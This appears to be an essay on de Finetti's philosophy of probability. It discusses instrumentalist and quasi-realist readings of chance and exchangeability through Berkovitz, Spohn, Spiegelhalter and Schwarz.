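In *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, the philosopher Joseph Berkovitz argues that de Finetti saw probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty. Berkovitz also argues that de Finetti used bets only to measure opinions a person already had, although many philosophers think he defined a probability by the bets a person would accept. De Finetti worried, for instance, that people might hide what they think when dealing with a shrewd bookmaker, and this worry would make no sense if the bets defined the opinion.

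De Finetti later preferred a method without a bookmaker. Each forecast is given a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose someone gives a drawing pin a probability of 0.7 of landing point up and also 0.7 of not doing so. The total penalty is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 however the pin falls, whereas forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.50. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a smaller total penalty whatever happens, so coherence has practical value.

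Both methods work only if someone can find out whether the event happened. Otherwise no bet pays out and no penalty falls due, so a person with incoherent opinions about the event loses no more than a person with coherent ones. Berkovitz thinks this is why de Finetti allowed probabilities only for verifiable events. The probability that at least one of two events happens is normally the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen. On Berkovitz's reading, this rule applies only if someone could verify the two events together, which quantum mechanics rules out for some pairs, such as a particle's exact position and its exact momentum. In *The World According to De Finetti*, Berkovitz (2011) argues that weaker coherence conditions apply to such pairs and uses them to examine Bell's theorem, a result about measurements on distant particles.

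### A prior that no bet can test

This restriction is a problem for a prior over a limiting frequency, because no finite record of tosses can verify such a frequency. A person could give probability 0.7 to both "θ is above one half" and "θ is at most one half" without ever losing money on bets about them. If the restriction is applied strictly, the weights in Q are therefore not probabilities.

They are still not arbitrary, because the person's probabilities for finite series determine them. Someone who follows Laplace's rule regards every number of point-up landings from 0 to 1,001 as equally probable in 1,001 tosses, and so gives a probability of one half to the event that most tosses land point up. Giving both that event and its opposite a probability of 0.7 would expose them to a Dutch book. Coherence therefore constrains Q indirectly, through events that people can check.

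Bernardo and Smith, by contrast, take the prior to be a belief about the limit itself. The two readings give the same forecasts but differ on how much two people disagree. Suppose Anna has a uniform prior, while Emil divides his weight equally among the thousand values 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on up to 0.9995. Their probabilities for any sequence of up to 300 tosses agree to within half a percent. If the prior is a belief about the limit, Emil is certain that θ is one of his thousand numbers and Anna is certain that it is not. An instrumentalist can say that they hardly disagree about anything.

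De Finetti did not apply his restriction rigidly. He admitted that the notion of a verifiable event is "often vague and illusive", and Berkovitz concludes that he accepted cases where verification is highly theoretical or idealised. The instrumentalist can adopt Bernardo and Smith's reading if an endless series of tosses is an acceptable idealisation. Otherwise, the prior is only a tool for producing forecasts.

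Even as a tool, a prior needs to be chosen carefully. De Finetti warned against two kinds of superficiality: thinking that any number will do because probability is subjective, and letting a standard procedure replace thought. He also saw nothing special about priors, since every probability depends on what a person knows at the time, and a prior is just the probability at the start of an inquiry. Berkovitz adds that any probability, even an objective one, is hard to assess when information is scanty.

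### Spohn and the reruns of the world

Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, wants to keep objective chance, but in *Chance and Necessity* he describes his position as hardly more than a reinterpretation of de Finetti. He develops it by criticising Lewis, who hoped that the whole pattern of actual events fixes the chances and found that this conflicts with the Principal Principle. Lewis later proposed amending the principle, but Spohn keeps it and gives up the claim that actual events fix the chances.

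Spohn has another reason for doing so. Lewis held that the true chances are those in the best system, the theory that best balances simplicity against the amount of information it gives about actual events. But people supply the standards of simplicity and balance, so chance seems to depend on them. Lewis hoped that in our world one system would come out best by any standards. Spohn doubts that any world could have a system that is best by every standard people might adopt.

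According to Spohn, not even complete knowledge of the actual world would reveal the chances for certain. A die changes physically as people throw it, so even an endless series of throws would not settle the chance on any one throw. Spohn therefore imagines running the whole world again and again, infinitely often, with the same chances each time. Someone who learned everything that happened in all the reruns would almost certainly end up with the right degrees of belief. In symbols, for any event A,

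C(A | all the reruns) = P(A)

with probability one, where C is the person's credence and P is the chance.

De Finetti's theorem explains how the person learns. The reruns are alike by stipulation, so Spohn thinks exchangeability is even more compelling for them than for real tosses. The person's beliefs about the reruns are then a mixture of i.i.d. models, one for each possible set of chances. If this mixture rules out no possible set of chances, the person's credences will approach the observed frequencies, whatever those are.

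Spohn then identifies a credence about a chance with a credence about where this learning would lead. If a tosser gives probability one half to the pin's chance of landing point up being 0.8, they also give probability one half to the reruns bringing their credence in that outcome to 0.8. This makes the Principal Principle a special case of the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated in 1984. Under the Reflection Principle, my present credence in A, given that my future credence in A will be x, should also be x. The principle applies only when my future self is better informed and thinking properly, which rules out Spohn's example of a future self who is drunk.

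Lewis thought that anyone who separates chance from actual events would struggle to explain why people should base their beliefs on a quantity in the outside world. Spohn answers that chance represents what they would believe if they knew far more. The reruns also supply a series of similar events when the actual world has none. Lewis's walker in the maze may never repeat the walk, but the reruns with the same history up to 11:00 contain infinitely many walks like it.

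This is a large concession by de Finetti's standards, because nobody could observe even one rerun, and the stipulation that all the reruns have the same chances already uses the idea of chance. Spohn accepts that a gap remains between chance and anything a person could learn. He says that the reruns explain how beliefs about chance work but do not define chance.

Spohn must also show that a projection can be objective. He lets the word "chance" refer to whatever people's actual standards yield, and keeps that reference fixed when imagining other situations. The pin's chance would then have been the same even if people had reasoned differently. Lewis had considered this move and called it "a cosmetic remedy only". In a 1996 letter to Spohn, he explained that the dependence on human standards remains and merely becomes harder to state. Spohn agrees that it remains, but thinks people need no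 more objectivity than this method provides.

### Acting as if chances existed

Diaconis and Skyrms offer a simpler view in *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2018). They call Q the "de Finetti prior". In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles reproduces, they say that if your beliefs are exchangeable, you reason "just as if you were Thomas Bayes". They conclude that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost", because the mathematics of learning from data stays the same.

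Spiegelhalter takes the theorem as a reason to act as if chances existed. In Scientific American, he uses a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people hospitalised with COVID-19 to illustrate how little inference depends on true probabilities. Among patients on ventilators, the drug reduced the daily risk of death by 29%. The analysis assumed that everyone in a group had the same underlying probability of surviving for 28 days. Spiegelhalter says this assumption was false but hardly mattered because the effect was so strong.

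The trial shows that an analysis can succeed with false assumptions about chances, but not that chances don't exist. Spiegelhalter's own explanation, that the underlying probability varies from patient to patient, sounds like a statement about chances. A follower of de Finetti would have to rephrase it, perhaps by saying that a well-informed doctor would not judge the patients exchangeable.

Spiegelhalter also allows exceptions. He accepts a "pseudo-objective" probability for dice, roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, which are so complex that they produce stable frequencies even if physical laws determine every result. He leaves quantum events out of his argument. Herrmann likewise explains in *chance is in the map not the territory* that his post played down quantum mechanics to focus on de Finetti's view. This leaves out the cases where objective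 chance is most plausible, including the radium atom.

Two replies question Spiegelhalter's conclusion on different grounds. In *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), Gelman accepts that probability does not exist, but only in the sense that straight lines and angles do not exist either. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground do not add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth is not flat. Gelman therefore sees no reason to single out probability. The comparison is helpful for a statistical model as a whole, but it does not remove the special difficulty with θ, because nobody can measure the chance of a single toss the way a surveyor can measure the angles of the triangle.

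In *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, Costa (2026) objects that treating probability "as if" it existed turns it into a convenient fiction. Costa argues that for de Finetti, probability is the logic of coherent belief, and its rules are not optional. This is right about degrees of belief, but Spiegelhalter recommends treating objective chance as if it existed. Costa's account is harder to reconcile with Berkovitz's, because Costa contrasts logical necessity with usefulness, whereas Berkovitz thinks that de Finetti justified coherence by its usefulness.

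### Why outcomes are evidence about chances

Schwarz gives the fullest recent defence of the idea that chance is a projection. He begins with a problem for realists who believe that chance is a basic feature of the world. In his example, God creates a world that contains a series of coin tosses. She turns a dial to set the chance of heads, and then chooses the result of every toss. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, she can choose any series of heads and tails, because all of them are compatible with the setting. These realists therefore need to explain why the results should be evidence of where the dial is set.

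Realists can calculate the answer from the Principal Principle, as Lewis did. Schwarz objects that nothing explains why beliefs about the dial and the results should be connected in this way. Defining chance as a frequency does not help. If a coin's chance of heads were the proportion of heads in its only ten tosses, and that proportion were one half, a head on the first toss would reduce the probability of a head on the second to 4/9. The tosses would not be independent given the chance, so the usual calculation would be wrong.

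De Finetti's account needs no extra principle to connect beliefs about chance with beliefs about results. It treats a belief about the chance as a pattern in the person's beliefs about the results, and the usual calculation follows from that pattern by the theorem. Realists can reply that the Principal Principle is part of what "chance" means, but Schwarz and Spohn both think that this doesn't explain why the principle should guide belief. De Finetti's account doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, however, since the results could still make all the forecasts fail.

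### From error theory to quasi-realism

A strict follower of de Finetti has beliefs only about results, treats the weights in Q as just notation, and cannot say that radium has a half-life. Schwarz calls this an error theory, which holds that a whole class of ordinary statements is mistaken because they presuppose something that does not exist, as modern readers think of statements about witches. If Diaconis and Skyrms mean this, Schwarz thinks "nothing is lost" is an exaggeration, since science would lose all its laws about chance.

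Schwarz prefers a form of quasi-realism, an approach the philosopher Simon Blackburn developed. In ethics, a quasi-realist might hold that "cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than describing a moral fact. The quasi-realist would then try to show that people may still call the claim true, argue about it and be mistaken about it. Schwarz tries to do the same for claims about chance, in four stages.

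He begins with Skyrms's pragmatic reduction, which treats the weights in Q as the person's beliefs about chance. This reduction is incomplete because Q assigns no probability to statements that combine chances with results, such as "the pin's chance is 0.8, and at least one of the next three tosses will land point up".

The second stage fills this gap by defining beliefs over pairs, each consisting of a series of results and a value of θ. The probability of a particular sequence with k ones in n tosses, together with θ lying in some range A, is

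∫_A θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dQ(θ).

The tosser who gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.8 assigns the combined statement a probability of 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.496. This requires no new opinions, because the tosser's beliefs about results determine Q, and Q determines this probability.

In the third stage, Schwarz turns to language. A series of results paired with a value of θ makes "the coin is biased towards heads" true or false, which the series alone does not. People can therefore accept or reject the statement in conversation, as they would any other. The table shows the forecasts of a listener who follows Laplace's rule, then accepts this statement as certain, and then sees the coin keep landing tails.

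| Tails so far, no heads | Probability of heads next, by Laplace's rule | After accepting that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.542 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.505 |

The listener now considers heads more likely than tails, and no run of tails can reverse this. On Schwarz's account, a speaker who calls the coin biased conveys this kind of expectation.

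With these three stages, people can already say that chances do not depend on anyone's beliefs. Someone can be certain that radium's half-life would stay the same if every physicist changed their mind, because that person's beliefs about results do not connect atomic decay with physicists' opinions. They can also admit that they may be wrong about the half-life. To evaluate what would have happened if people had believed something else, Schwarz keeps the actual chances fixed, as Spohn does, and Lewis's complaint about a cosmetic remedy applies here too.

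### The return of a correct prior

Schwarz accepts that this may not feel objective enough. He imagines two scientists who see the same data but have very different symmetries in their beliefs. One writes in a textbook that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, and the other writes that it is 42 years. Each can call the other wrong, but people will want to say the second is *objectively* wrong.

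Data would normally settle the matter. If the half-life is 42 seconds, about 500 of 1,000 atoms should decay in the first 42 seconds. If it is 42 years, the probability that at least one atom decays in that time is about 1 in 46,000. Only a scientist with an extreme prior could see 500 decays and still believe the half-life is 42 years. But a prior that gives no weight to short half-lives is coherent, so nothing in the first three stages makes it irrational.

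In the fourth stage, which Schwarz calls optional, such priors count as irrational. This stage assumes that objective criteria select a correct prior, or a set of correct priors, over results. Applying the theorem to this prior gives correct beliefs about chance, which rational people should adopt. The Principal Principle then becomes a rule for everyone, including confused people whose opinions about chance do not fit their opinions about results.

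This restores the idea that reason alone can justify a prior, which de Finetti rejected, and it limits the freedom he gave coherent people to disagree. It does not restore objective chance, because the correct prior is a standard for beliefs and not a physical quantity. It also raises a question much like the one about God's dial, since no series of results could verify which prior is correct, and Schwarz does not specify the criteria for choosing it.

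The fourth stage also conflicts with Schwarz's view that an ideally rational person would expect an alternating series to continue alternating. On that view the ideal prior is not exchangeable, so the theorem cannot turn it into beliefs about a constant chance, at least without first setting the patterned series aside. Quasi-realists who want the fourth stage need a correct prior that also has the right symmetry, and ideal rationality does not seem to provide one.

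### An argument from limited minds

Schwarz therefore looks to the limits of real minds to explain the symmetry. Fifty coin tosses have 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, which is more than a quadrillion. Nobody could store a separate probability for each and revise them all after every toss. A person could instead store a beta distribution over θ, which needs only two numbers, and add 1 to one of them after each toss. Schwarz suggests that the brain uses something like this method, which would explain why people's beliefs are roughly exchangeable.

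Exchangeability alone reduces the quadrillion probabilities to fifty, and the beta family reduces those fifty to two.

Limited memory also does not require exchangeability. The forecaster who moves a fifth of the way towards each new result stores only one number, yet the order of the results affects the forecasts. Someone who expects each toss to repeat the last with probability 2/3 needs to remember only the last result. Schwarz's argument makes it plausible that people use some compact method, but it does not explain why they would use a symmetric one. Perhaps symmetric methods have worked well for the things people usually forecast, though a realist would then ask why they worked.

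This is a conjecture about minds, and psychological experiments could count for or against it. De Finetti's theorem, by contrast, applies to anyone with infinitely exchangeable beliefs, however their brain stores them. The conjecture also reverses de Finetti's order of explanation. If the brain stores a distribution over θ, the parameter comes first and the symmetry follows from it. Deriving the symmetry takes only the easy half of the theorem, which says that mixtures of i.i.d. distributions are exchangeable. Schwarz acknowledges that, on this account, the theorem isn't needed to explain where beliefs about chance come from.

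He concludes that the reality of chances is an illusion created by the way the brain stores information. This goes further than his argument supports. If the brain stores beliefs as opinions about θ, people would tend to believe in chances whether or not any existed, so widespread belief in chances is poor evidence that they exist. But the brain presumably also stores information about distances and weights compactly, and nobody concludes that distances and weights are therefore illusions.
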